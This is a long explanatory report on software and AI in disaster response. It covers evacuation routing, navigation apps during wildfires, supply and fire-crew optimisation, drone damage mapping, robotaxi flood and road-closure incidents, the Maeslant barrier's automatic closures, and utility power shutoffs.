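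The estimate assumes that the reversed lane opens the moment the fire reaches the bypass. Each minute police spent setting it up would have let about eight fewer vehicles out, so a 40-minute delay would have halved the gain. In lighter traffic the extra lane let out only 140 more vehicles, and nobody knows exactly how many cars were trying to leave. The simulation also can't be used to estimate how many of the people who died would have lived. But the main conclusion follows from simple arithmetic and applies to any town with one narrow way out. Lu and colleagues recommend planning for exits in more than one direction, because opening the southern roads was critical to clearing the town.

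### Reversing a motorway and controlling junctions

Contraflow means reversing a road's inbound lanes to carry outbound traffic. On a motorway, officers close every inbound slip road, drive the whole stretch to make sure it is empty, and then direct outbound cars across the central reservation. This takes hours and many officers, and one car still travelling inbound can cause a head-on crash.

After Hurricane Floyd in 1999, several southern US states wrote plans to reverse inbound lanes during evacuations. Some drivers leaving Charleston, South Carolina, had spent more than twelve hours on a journey that normally takes about two. Planners commonly estimate that reversing both inbound lanes of a four-lane motorway raises its outbound capacity by about two thirds. Capacity doesn't double because drivers are slower on unfamiliar lanes with the signs facing away from them. In the hurricane example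 in the evacuation section, 62,800 vehicles needed 26 hours to leave at 2,400 an hour. At 4,000 an hour they would need about 16, which saves roughly as much time as the better storm forecasts did.

Contraflow, which reverses a motorway's inbound lanes, adds outbound capacity only as far as the next bottleneck. If four outbound lanes merge into two at the end of the reversed stretch, the queue forms there instead, perhaps far from fuel and water. Contraflow also blocks the buses, fuel lorries and ambulances that need to come in. During Hurricane Irma, Florida instead let traffic use the hard shoulder on some motorways, which adds less capacity but leaves the inbound lanes open. Software can help planners compare these options days ahead by simulating how long each would take and where queues would form.

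Officers at junctions can often do more than an extra lane. They can wave evacuation traffic through a red light for ten minutes, stop people from driving back in for their belongings, and spot a fallen pole that no sensor has reported. But they are not always right. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that a barricade in Lahaina turned car after car back towards the fire, and that one family that drove around it reached safety. The road beyond had fallen power lines, and the police chief denied that officers had stopped people from leaving. Either way, a closure that made sense because of the power lines became dangerous when the fire arrived, and someone needed to notice the change and reopen the road.

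### Navigation apps and the fires of 2017

On 6 December 2017 the Skirball fire broke out beside the 405 in Los Angeles and closed part of the motorway. LAist reported in *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* that the police soon warned drivers against using apps such as Google Maps and Waze to find a way round. One driver complained on Twitter that Waze had suggested a route through the fire to save him eight minutes, according to the television station KARE 11.

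The apps recommended these streets because the data showed no traffic in the evacuated neighbourhoods, according to a motion by local officials that Orange County Coast reported. An app that estimates speed from its users' phones can't tell whether a street is quiet because it is a good short cut or because everyone has fled, so in an evacuation its usual rule of steering drivers away from congestion sends them towards the danger.

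It is unclear how many people the apps put at risk. In Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*, a police spokeswoman said that the department knew of no specific driver whom an app had led to a fire and that the warning was a precaution. HotHardware's *Google's Waze Navigation Rerouting AI Directed Drivers Through Raging California Wildfires* describes the best-documented case, in which Waze sent a USA Today reporter up a back street towards the fire, but a police officer was blocking the street. CBS News reported that the police had posted officers at key junctions to stop drivers from entering by mistake.

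Waze worked with the city's transport department to close dangerous stretches of road in the app. It had closed about 110 by Thursday morning, the day after the fire began, according to a Mashable report in the AI Incident Database. Carrier Management (2017) put the number at about 150 that day. The company admitted that it was struggling to keep up with the fast-moving fires.

Agencies and apps have since become better connected. Google Maps has shown the boundaries of large wildfires since 2020 and can warn drivers who are approaching one. Since July 2026, agencies that keep their road closures in software from the mapping company Esri can send them directly to Google Maps and Waze, according to Mitchell in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*. More than 100 communities were already contributing closures to Esri's programme, which is few compared with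 the thousands of local emergency agencies in the United States.

Someone still has to enter each closure and opening. Lahaina's roads changed six times in less than three and a half hours, and two of those changes opened a way out. An app that received the closures but not the openings would have kept drivers away from the southern exits. In an office with one employee, that person may be too busy to record closures or openings.

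A list of closures also doesn't show which open roads are unsuitable. In November 2023 Google Maps gave drivers returning from Las Vegas a short cut along a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but an Arizona sheriff warned people about the app again in the summer of 2026, according to *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026). A track like that may be passable for one car but not for three hundred, and the first to get stuck blocks the rest. A human driver can at least turn round on seeing flames or deep water, which driverless cars don't always do, as the next section describes.

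### Advice that no officer has heard of

Better data for the apps solves only part of the problem, because officers on the road also need to know which routes the apps are giving drivers. Suppose an officer at a junction is keeping a road clear for fire engines, and the software detects that the road is empty and sends 500 cars an hour towards it. The officer has to turn back each car, and the queue blocks the engines. If the officer then waves the cars into a car park, as happened at the shopping centre in Lahaina, the software detects a jam and may send the next group through another junction, where nobody is expecting them.

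Reversed lanes are the most dangerous case. If an app shows a lane as open to outbound traffic before officers have cleared it, outbound cars will meet inbound traffic head-on. If it fails to show the reversal, it may direct a nurse driving to work onto a slip road that now leads into oncoming evacuation traffic. Both errors can happen even when the routing software works correctly, because its map is a few minutes out of date.

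An agency can reduce the risk by making roads easier to close than to open. An officer who sees fire on a street should be able to close it in every app, by phone or radio, without anyone's approval. If the closure is a mistake and other roads are open, some drivers will have to take a detour. The agency should not open a road, reverse a lane or send heavy traffic somewhere new until officers at the affected junctions confirm they are ready. Closing the last road out of a neighbourhood can trap people, so when an officer does so, the software should immediately alert a commander, who decides whether to keep it shut and what the residents should do instead.

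### Which routing decisions to delegate

No officer can approve a route for each of 60,000 vehicles, and traffic changes within minutes, so there is a strong case for letting software divide traffic among open roads. An error usually delays drivers by some minutes, and the operator can change the advice for later cars, though not for those already in the queue. A person can quickly check that every road the software may use is open and leads away from the danger, but can't easily check whether 60 or 65 percent of cars should take the bypass. Nobody has yet tested a learned policy like the Michigan one in a real evacuation. Until someone does, an agency could let software adjust the split within narrow limits around a plan that engineers have already simulated, with a person watching the traffic and able to stop the software.

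Reversing a motorway fails most of the five questions. In a hurricane, officials have hours to decide, a mistake can kill people, and turning the lanes back takes almost as long as reversing them. A named state official should decide, and the officers on the road should confirm that the lanes are empty before any sign or app changes. A fast wildfire doesn't leave time for both approvals, so the police commander on the spot should have the authority in advance to reverse one lane of a road like Lahaina's, with the barriers stored beside it.

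If the traffic data stop arriving, the software has no basis for changing its advice. Signs and apps should then return to the planned split of traffic between routes, leaving out any road officers have closed, and officers at the junctions should take over directing traffic.

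## Sending crews, supplies and vehicles

Fire engines, food and water have to go in while evacuees drive out, often on the same roads. There is rarely enough of anything at first, so someone must decide who waits. Software can compare far more plans than a dispatcher can, but people first have to define what makes one plan better than another.

### Five trucks and two places

Optimisation software scores possible plans by a chosen measure, called the objective. To plan deliveries, it also needs the number of trucks, the travel times on open roads, and a forecast of how many people in each place will need supplies.

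Suppose a county has 12 hours and five trucks, each carrying supplies for 1,000 people. A town of 15,000 is a four-hour round trip from the depot, so each truck can go there three times. An isolated village of 1,000 is a twelve-hour round trip, so a truck that goes there can make no other trips.

| Plan | People supplied in the town | People supplied in the village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five trucks go to the town | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
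| One truck goes to the village | 12,000 | 1,000 | 13,000 |

If the objective is to supply as many people as possible, the program sends every truck to the town. If everyone needs fresh water every 12 hours, it makes the same plan every shift, and the village never gets a delivery.

No data can show which plan is right. Each delivery to the village means three fewer for the town, so the trip is worthwhile only if a villager's supplies count for more than three times a townsperson's. An official might well think they do, since people in the town may find an open shop or a neighbour with water to spare. This is a judgement about who goes without, so someone residents can vote out should make it, as with the decision to evacuate. If nobody makes the choice, the software will still follow an objective, probably one the vendor picked.

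Officials can choose before the storm, because they already know the distances and the number of trucks. They can run the program in advance and see that a rule such as "every community gets a delivery in the first 12 hours" would mean 2,000 fewer deliveries here. Choosing early also gives them options that lose fewer deliveries. If the county stored a few days' water in the village school before the season, all five trucks could go to the town.

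Better information can also remove the dilemma. If 3,000 people have already left the town, four trucks can supply everyone still there, and the fifth can go to the village without leaving anyone in the town short. But if a bridge just before the village is down, the fifth truck will spend 12 hours on the road without delivering anything.

### Which crews go to which fire

Fire crews are harder to assign than trucks, because the work a crew does today changes how many crews the fire needs tomorrow. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) combines a forecast of each fire's growth with a program that assigns crews to many fires over 14 days. The paper covers hotshot crews, highly trained teams of about 20 firefighters who travel between fires across the United States.

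The study uses 8,336 daily records of fire growth from 2015 to 2024, matched with weather, terrain, vegetation and satellite data. Commanders send more crews to the fires they expect to be worst, so a simple regression on these records suggests that crews make fires grow. The researchers corrected for this with a method called double machine learning. One model predicts a fire's growth over the next day from the conditions, and another predicts how many crews a fire in those conditions usually gets. For example, if the models predict 500 acres of growth and four crews, but the fire had six crews and grew by 400 acres, then two extra crews are associated with 100 acres less growth. A third model estimates this relationship across all the records. The correction fails if commanders acted on something that nobody recorded.

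The assignment program lists possible plans for each fire, each with the number of crews used per day and the area that would burn. It also lists possible routes for each crew, including travel and rest. It picks one plan per fire and one route per crew so that enough crews arrive each day. It then calculates how much an extra crew would help at each fire on each day, uses these values to add better plans and routes to the lists, and chooses again. On a laptop, it found plans within about 1.2 percent of the best possible for up to 113 fires.

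The researchers simulated the summers of 2023 and 2024. The table shows how many acres each method would have saved compared with sending no crews, according to their growth model.

| How crews are assigned | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fires first | 52,000 | 55,000 |
| Nearest fires first | 65,000 | 87,000 |
| Fires where one more crew would save most by the next day | 72,000 | 99,000 |
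| Optimised over 14 days | 148,000 | 184,000 |

The optimised plan saved about twice as much land as the best simple rule, or roughly 80,000 more acres a summer. But it saved only 4.3 percent of the area that would have burned without crews in 2023, and 2.1 percent in 2024.

The comparison probably overstates the program's advantage over the simple rules. The researchers used the same growth model to produce the plans and to score them. The program also treated each fire's start and growth as known for the whole 14 days, while the simple rules looked at most one day ahead. When the researchers tested the growth model on the 2023 and 2024 fires, it explained only 29 percent of the variation in daily growth, and adding the number of crews did not improve its predictions. They also built the model so that extra crews never make a fire grow faster. This is a sensible assumption, but part of the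 estimated benefit of crews comes from it.

The program's only objective was to reduce acres burned. The Palisades and Eaton fires together burned 37,469 acres, less than half of what the program would supposedly save in a summer, yet they destroyed or damaged 18,315 buildings and killed 31 people. A program that counts only acres could rank fires like these below a larger one in empty forest. Boussioux and colleagues note that users could add communities to the objective. But the researchers also left out days on which a fire grew by more than 4,000 acres, so the model has not learned from the fastest fires.

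Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service told Falconer that research like this could help, but "I don't think we know yet to what degree." He wants fire officials to keep control of strategy and said a machine lacks 30 years of firefighting experience. The study can't show how much that experience helps, because it compared the program with simple rules, not with dispatchers' actual decisions. A dispatch centre could learn more by running the program every morning for a season without acting on its plans, then reviewing the days when dispatchers disagreed with it.

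### Supplies that FEMA lost sight of

An assignment program also needs data on where the supplies are. FEMA often lacked this information after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017. DHS OIG's *FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process* (2020), an audit by the inspector general of FEMA's parent department, found that the agency lost track of about 38 percent of its shipments to the island, worth an estimated $257 million. Nearly all of them were meals and water. Delivered shipments took 69 days on average, including 48 days in FEMA's custody on the island.

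Most of the untracked goods were probably not lost. FEMA later searched more than 3,000 containers and said it could not find 19, with contents worth $303,000, but the auditors thought the records were too poor to establish the true loss. Municipalities that answered the auditors' survey said the first food and water took an average of 10 days to reach survivors, and only 8 of 30 received enough water in the first delivery.

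FEMA already had a tracking system, the Logistics Supply Chain Management System, in which staff enter each order. They can also attach GPS transponders to trailers and containers to follow shipments. After Hurricane Maria, headquarters entered orders late or not at all, so workers in Jacksonville, Florida, often learned what a shipment contained only when it arrived. FEMA did not make full use of the transponders, and some did not work properly once attached, Good Morning America reported. In January 2018, staff changed the final location of 2,402 shipments to "unknown".

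FEMA still uses this system, and trackers that report by satellite, which would keep working when phone masts fail, have become common. But FEMA's responsibility ends when a state takes over the goods, so a county has to track pallets for the last few miles itself to know whether they reached a particular village. In Puerto Rico, a simple rule that flagged any container that had not moved for two days would have been more useful than better optimisation. Optimisation would not have fixed the problem, because the program would have planned with the wrong container locations.

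### Maps of damage and blocked roads

Once the wind drops, dispatchers need to know which neighbourhoods have the worst damage and which roads a truck can use. CLARKE, a system from Texas A&M University, maps both from drone pictures. The drone team stitches its pictures into one large image. The software then lays known building outlines and road lines over the image and labels each one by how damaged it looks. A person checks the labels before emergency managers receive the map. Florida used CLARKE after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. The system can label 2,000 houses in roughly seven minutes, according to Texas A&M (2025).

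Thomas Manzini, who helped develop CLARKE, ran tabletop exercises in which emergency managers in Florida talked through an imagined disaster. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* reports that the managers were open to using maps that were only 50 percent accurate if the maps arrived within a day. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how the map is used. The usual damage scale has four grades, from no damage to destroyed, so a map that is right half the time is about twice as accurate as a random guess. Many of its errors also cancel out when a manager compares whole neighbourhoods. But a map that is right half the time about whether a road is open is no better than a coin toss, and searchers should not use a map with that accuracy to decide which houses to skip.

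The largest test of CLARKE on new places was in May 2026, during a disaster exercise for drone teams in Florida and Missouri. In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared the system's labels with their own on nine maps. It scored 0.834 out of 1 for 320 buildings, and they judged this part of the system mature. But there had been no disaster, and only 31 of the buildings had any damage. The score is effectively the share of correct labels, so a map that marked every building undamaged would have scored about 0.9. The exercise was therefore a weak test of how well the system finds wrecked houses, a limitation of exercises that the researchers acknowledge.

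*HASTE* (2026) describes how Microsoft's AI for Good lab mapped Lahaina after the 2023 fire. Satellite images became available at 9 a.m., and by 1 p.m. the lab had delivered a map showing 1,700 damaged buildings. The map was about 97 percent accurate, though burned houses are probably among the easiest damage to recognise from above. After Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar, about a fifth of the buildings marked as damaged on the lab's first map were undamaged.

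CLARKE did much worse on roads. In the May exercise it labelled 35.3 percent of the road length as damaged, when only about 5 percent was. Even if it caught every real obstruction, about six out of seven flagged kilometres were fine. Public road maps often don't line up exactly with the drone image, so the software was partly assessing the verge instead of the road. Shadows and dark tarmac also caused errors. Manzini and colleagues concluded that the road maps were not ready for use.

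The harm from such errors depends on how the map is used. After Debby and Helene, Florida's responders immediately inspected the roads that the software flagged but largely ignored the ones it labelled clear, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025). A false alarm therefore led only to a quick inspection, but a fallen tree that the software missed could go unnoticed until a truck reached it. If the map went straight into delivery software, nobody would check the flagged roads either. The village in the truck example could then lose its delivery because the mapping software flagged a shadow across its only road.

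Checking the maps is difficult. Manzini and colleagues want a person skilled in machine learning to do it, and warn that developers could be legally liable for harm from unchecked maps. Few county offices employ such a person. In the exercise, analysis took three and a half minutes on average, but uploading the images took about an hour, even with the phone network intact. Running the software on the drone team's laptop would save most of that hour, though the expert would then need another way to see the results. Emergency managers may not ask for this check. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025), which describes training 91 practitioners from 57 agencies, found that they had surprisingly little interest in the model's accuracy.

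### Cars without drivers

Driverless vehicles can also carry supplies and passengers, but their software has to decide what to do at a flooded road. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty taxis came to a flooded road in San Antonio. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove in, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026). The flood washed it into Salado Creek. Another empty Waymo had become stuck in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

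Waymo recalled 3,791 cars to change their software. While working on a permanent fix, it limited their access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). About a week later, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reports.

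The car's sensors worked in San Antonio, but the car slowed down when it should have stopped. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle but not for moving water of unknown depth. People also drive into floodwater, and around half of US flood drownings involve a vehicle. Developers can give a car a strict rule to stop wherever water hides the road surface, and the car will follow it more consistently than people do. The rule would also stop the car at many harmless puddles.

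Waymo's cars also drove onto roads that people had closed. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents involving closed freeway work zones. The company suspended freeway rides in May 2026 and began restoring them on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

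On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that before returning, the company must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in other states.

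Emergency managers should take these incidents seriously even though nobody was hurt, because closed roads and officers directing traffic by hand are normal in a disaster. A car that tries to pass a police blockade on an ordinary day might do the same where officers have reversed the lanes for an evacuation. Power outages can also cause trouble, as one did in San Francisco (see the section on human oversight).

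### The crash record

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes in 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Hughes cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026) that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Even so, differences in reporting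 would have to be very large to explain a gap this wide.

A good average can hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles. Suppose, for illustration, that one mile in every 100,000 was through floodwater, and that Waymo's cars crashed there 100 times as often as human drivers do on ordinary roads. This would add only about one crash to the 185, too few to notice in the average. The crash record is therefore good evidence for letting these cars carry passengers on a normal day, but weak evidence for letting them drive through an evacuation zone.

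In a disaster, a driverless vehicle could take water to a village without putting a driver in danger or stopping for one to rest. But if it got stuck, it might block the only road in.

### Applying the five questions

Officials can reasonably delegate supply deliveries to software once they have chosen the objective. Planners usually have hours to work with, a dispatcher can redirect a truck by radio, and agencies can test the software on past storms. A person can also easily see whether a plan leaves anyone out. The software could therefore assign routine deliveries with a human on the loop, as long as a named official approves any plan that leaves a community without supplies. Needs vary too much to send everyone on a list the same amount, an approach that works for cash paid on the basis of a flood forecast.

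People should keep deciding where to send wildfire crews. A bad assignment can put firefighters in danger or leave a town undefended, and moving a crew back can take a day. Dispatch centres plan over days, so they have time for a person to review assignments. The evidence for the optimiser also comes entirely from simulations that leave out the fastest-growing fires.

Software can safely use a damage map to choose where a drone or an inspector goes next, since a mistake wastes one trip and the visit corrects the map. It shouldn't close a road to supply trucks or take a house off a search list until a person has looked at the image.

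A driverless car has only seconds to react to water on the road, so a person can't approve its decision in time. Stopping is usually easy to undo, unlike driving into a flood, so the car should be free to stop or turn round by itself but should need a person's permission to pass a closure. Companies could also withdraw their cars automatically whenever the Weather Service issues a flash flood warning for the area. That might strand a household that had planned to leave by driverless taxi, so a county's evacuation plan should not rely on these taxis.

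All of these systems can lose their connection in a storm. As a fallback for supply deliveries, each truck can carry a paper list of the next day's stops, which the driver follows until the dispatcher is back on the radio.

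## Closing flood barriers and cutting power

Engineers automated a few emergency decisions long before the current interest in AI. In the Netherlands, a computer shuts a barrier across the main shipping route to Rotterdam, and in California, devices on power lines cut power to whole valleys to prevent fires. These systems follow fixed rules that people wrote, whereas most AI models learn their behaviour from data. An agency can check a fixed rule in ways that it can't check a learned model, so the good record of these systems only partly supports delegating decisions to AI.

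### The computer that closes the Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier stands on the New Waterway, the channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. Its two gates, each 210 metres wide, rest in docks on the banks. To close the channel, they float out until they meet, fill with water and sink to the bottom. The Maeslant barrier and the smaller Hartel barrier nearby protect about two million people.

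A computer system called BOS decides when to close both barriers. It predicts the water level from data such as wind speed and direction, and starts a closure if the prediction exceeds 3.0 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, further inland. Both heights are relative to the Dutch reference level, roughly average sea level. According to *Intelligent decision and support system control flood barrier*, by CGI, the company behind BOS, the system makes a new prediction every ten minutes. During a closure, BOS sends commands one at a time to the software that moves the gates, and waits for a report that each step is complete before sending the next.

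Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, who wrote about the system's development, translate its name as "Decision & Support System". In practice it does much more than support decisions. It acts by itself, while an operating team supervises and can intervene.

The design contract allowed the barrier to fail at most once in 1,000 attempts to close, and the builders made the procedure fully automatic to keep human error out of it, according to *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. Shortage of time was not the reason, since a storm surge usually gives many hours' notice.

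The automatic barrier was much less reliable than its builders had calculated. In 2003 the consultancy NRG put the chance of a failed closure at about one in ten. NRG estimated a failure probability for each software task, and even the lowest was higher than the builders' single estimate for all the software. The builders had also assumed a better safety organisation than the barrier's operator, the Dutch waterways agency Rijkswaterstaat, had set up.

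Rijkswaterstaat then asked how much harm a looser limit would do. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (Bijl, 2006), a study for the agency, found that if one failure in 100 were allowed, the dikes behind the barrier would have to withstand water levels up to 20 centimetres higher. Only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike would need raising, so the government accepted one in 100, which is now the legal limit.

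To reach even that limit, Rijkswaterstaat had to bring people back into the procedure. It formally counted on staff to repair or work around faults during a closure, and it improved maintenance. If the machinery fails in one of every ten closures and staff correct nine of every ten failures, the barrier fails once in 100 closures. A contract notice in Tenders Electronic Daily (2023), the European Union's procurement journal, describes these staff as an important part of meeting the legal limit. When an upgrade to the control system ran late and made a failure more likely, Rijkswaterstaat called in extra staff to compensate.

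Such a team needs practice, but gets little from a barrier that almost never closes. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, report that Rijkswaterstaat struggles to attract young technicians and keep them long enough to pass on knowledge of a unique machine. They also built a prototype simulator that replays past closures from recorded measurements. The agency tests the barriers every month and closes them once a year. Mooyaart finds that managers still have difficulty meeting the limit, and estimates that failures to close account for more than 70 percent of the flood frequency in Rotterdam.

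### Why a fixed rule is easier to check

Test closures alone could never show that the barrier is reliable enough. If each closure fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 100 closures fails, the chance of 300 successes in a row is about 5 percent. An agency would therefore need about 300 closures without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. At one closure a year, that would take about 300 years for the first and 3,000 for the second. CGI estimates that proving the reliability of BOS by testing would have taken at least 2,000 years.

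Engineers can instead examine the rules themselves. In model checking, a program works through every state that a model of the software can reach, looking for one that breaks a written requirement, such as that the gates never sink before they have met. If it finds one, it lists the steps that led there, according to slides from Interreg North Sea (2026), a European cooperation programme. Visscher's *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software* describes a project that modelled the software driving the gates and checked 17 required properties. The software's description runs to more than 500 pages. The check covered faulty sensors but left out a few situations that produced too many states to work through.

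This method can prove that the gates will close when the prediction exceeds 3.0 metres, but not that the prediction is accurate or that 3.0 metres is the right threshold. Rijkswaterstaat could therefore use an AI model for the forecast and keep the fixed rule for the gates. The proof would still hold, and forecasters could test the AI model separately on past storms. If a single neural network turned wind readings directly into gate commands, engineers would have no written threshold to check. They could test the network on thousands of simulated storms, but it might still give an unexpected command in a storm unlike any of them.

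Software that stays unchanged also builds up a track record. The Dutch government's advisory board on IT projects, Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, reviewed a plan to replace some of the software that moves the gates. Its report, *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), counts about 2,100 incidents at the two barriers over twelve years, none of them traceable to that software. The board advised Rijkswaterstaat to keep the old code and replace only the hardware, because new code would have to be proven reliable from the beginning. The same argument applies to a learned model each time its developer retrains it.

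### Storm Pia, 21 December 2023

According to *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official report on storm Pia (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the barrier first closed automatically at its normal threshold 26 years after it opened. It had closed in a storm in November 2007, but the operator had lowered the threshold that season to test the barrier.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 a.m. | BOS pages the operating team |
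| About 3 a.m. | The team is complete at both barriers; BOS expects to close at 8:10 p.m. |
| 12:10 p.m. | The port receives an advance warning |
| 4:30 p.m. | The port receives a request to stop shipping, with two hours to do so |
| 6:30 p.m. | Signals at the barrier turn red |
| 8:10 p.m. | The gates float out |
| About 9:30 p.m. | Both gates are on the bottom |
| About 2 a.m. | The river behind the barrier is now higher than the sea |
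| About 5 a.m. | Shipping resumes |

Some accounts say officials were still discussing a manual closure when the computer began closing the gates on its own. The official report mentions no such discussion, and the gates moved at exactly the time BOS had given 17 hours earlier. Staff may have talked about closing by hand as a precaution, but they are very unlikely to have been surprised when the computer acted. The team's job was to step in if BOS failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, and neither happened.

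That morning Rijkswaterstaat's forecasters predicted exactly 3.00 metres at Rotterdam if the barrier stayed open, while the rule requires a prediction above 3.00. BOS makes its own calculation, which must have come out slightly higher. A committee might have argued for hours over a forecast this close to the threshold. It is hard to establish afterwards whether the closure was necessary, because the closed barrier kept the water at Rotterdam down to 2.44 metres. But on the coast the water rose 3 centimetres higher than predicted, so the closure was probably justified under the rule.

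A needless closure would have been fairly cheap. Closing the barrier costs the port 10 million euros a day, and about 300 ships pass it daily, according to DutchNews' *Rotterdam’s massive storm surge barrier passes its annual test* (2023). Signals were red for ten and a half hours, which at that rate comes to about 4.4 million euros. Some traffic continues during a closure, since ships from the sea can still reach the Caland and Beer canals, according to the Port of Rotterdam's test-closure notice *Nieuwe Waterweg / Hartelkanaal (097/2023)* (2023). Even if a flood would cost only one billion euros, the cost-loss rule would justify closing at a flood probability of 0.44 percent.

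Leaving the gates shut too long is also dangerous, because the Rhine and Meuse keep flowing and the water rises behind the gates. For this reason, the law in 2006 set a stricter limit on failures to open (one in 10,000) than on failures to close.

At the Eastern Scheldt barrier, further south, Rijkswaterstaat uses people and machines in the opposite order. Staff normally start the closure, and an emergency system is available if that fails, according to the agency's *Precision work on the Eastern Scheldt Barrier* (2025).

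### Power lines that switch themselves off

A tree that touches a power line can produce an electric arc that drops hot metal into dry grass. Protective equipment normally waits a moment before cutting the current, so that the fuse nearest the fault can blow first and only a few houses lose power. The heat released is roughly the arc's power multiplied by its duration, so cutting the current after a tenth of a second instead of a full second reduces the heat by about 90 percent. But equipment further up the line then trips before the fuse blows, and everyone beyond that equipment loses power.

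California's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), adopted these fast settings in July 2021, soon after the Dixie fire began. A tree had fallen against one of its lines, and fuses cut two of the three wires but left the third live. When a worker reached the remote spot about ten hours later, a fire was already burning, and it spread over almost a million acres.

PG&E reports that lines with the fast settings started 68 percent fewer fires in 2022 than the average for 2018 to 2020, and 72 percent fewer in 2023. Weather and tree trimming also changed over those years, so the settings may not explain the whole drop. But Cody Warner, Duncan Callaway and Meredith Fowlie, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, also found a large effect, and estimated that the settings prevented damage much more cheaply than trimming trees or burying lines.

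The outages were hard on some communities. In the first three months, the state regulator counted more than 500, affecting about 560,000 customers. Rural residents complained that the power failed without warning, sometimes several times in a few weeks, shutting off their well pumps, medical equipment and internet. The regulator told PG&E to reduce the disruption, and the company adjusted the equipment so that each fault would cut power to fewer homes. Even so, there were more than 2,000 outages in 2022, after PG&E extended the settings to far more lines.

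PG&E automates only the power cut itself. Staff use fire-weather forecasts to decide on which days to use the settings that cut power faster, and crews inspect a line before they restore power, because a broken wire could start a fire. A wire lying on dry ground may carry too little current to trip the equipment, so PG&E has been adding devices designed to detect such faults.

### Planned power shutoffs

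When forecasters expect dangerous winds, a utility can switch lines off before anything touches them. PG&E's meteorologists combine forecasts of wind and humidity with estimates of how dry the vegetation is. Some of their models use machine learning, trained on past outages and fires, to estimate how likely a line is to start a fire. These models inform the decision to cut power, but a senior manager makes it. The fast settings, by contrast, work automatically and don't use machine learning.

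The largest shutoffs came in October 2019. PG&E cut power to about 730,000 customers on 9 October and to more than 900,000 later that month, some of them for days. After the first shutoff, inspectors found more than 100 places where wind had damaged equipment. Any of these might have started a fire if the line had been live, but nobody knows how many would have.

PG&E handled the warnings badly. Its website failed when customers needed it, and about 50,000 customers received no advance notice, including about 1,100 who depended on medical equipment. The regulator fined the company 106 million dollars in 2021. The shutoffs also did not prevent the Kincade fire, which started under a high-voltage line on 23 October 2019. PG&E had turned off smaller lines nearby but left this one on because the forecast did not meet its criteria for shutting off large lines.

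A power shutoff can do as much harm as some fires. It stops lifts and home ventilators, and it can cut off the phones people need to receive an evacuation order. A manager has a day or more to weigh these harms, so there is little reason to take the decision away from them. A learned model would also be hard to improve from experience, because once the power is off, no one can observe whether the line would have started a fire. Similarly, no one can observe how high the water would have risen in Rotterdam if the barrier had stayed open.

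### Releasing water from a dam

Suppose a storm will send 1,000 million cubic metres of water into a reservoir over two days, and the reservoir has room for 600 million. The operators have to release the other 400 million while it rains, an average of about 2,300 cubic metres a second. If they start a day early and release 1,500 a second, they make room for another 130 million, and the average during the storm falls to about 1,600. That might keep a town downstream dry. But if the storm turns away, the operators have lost 130 million cubic metres of drinking water and may have flooded roads unnecessarily.

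Engineers at Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, faced this choice in January 2011. Under their manual, they were to keep rural bridges open at low lake levels, protect the city at higher levels, and finally protect the dam itself, because its collapse would be far worse than any release. They released fairly little water at first. On 11 January extreme rain filled the lake so fast that they had to release about 7,500 cubic metres a second, and the river flooded thousands of homes in Brisbane and Ipswich.

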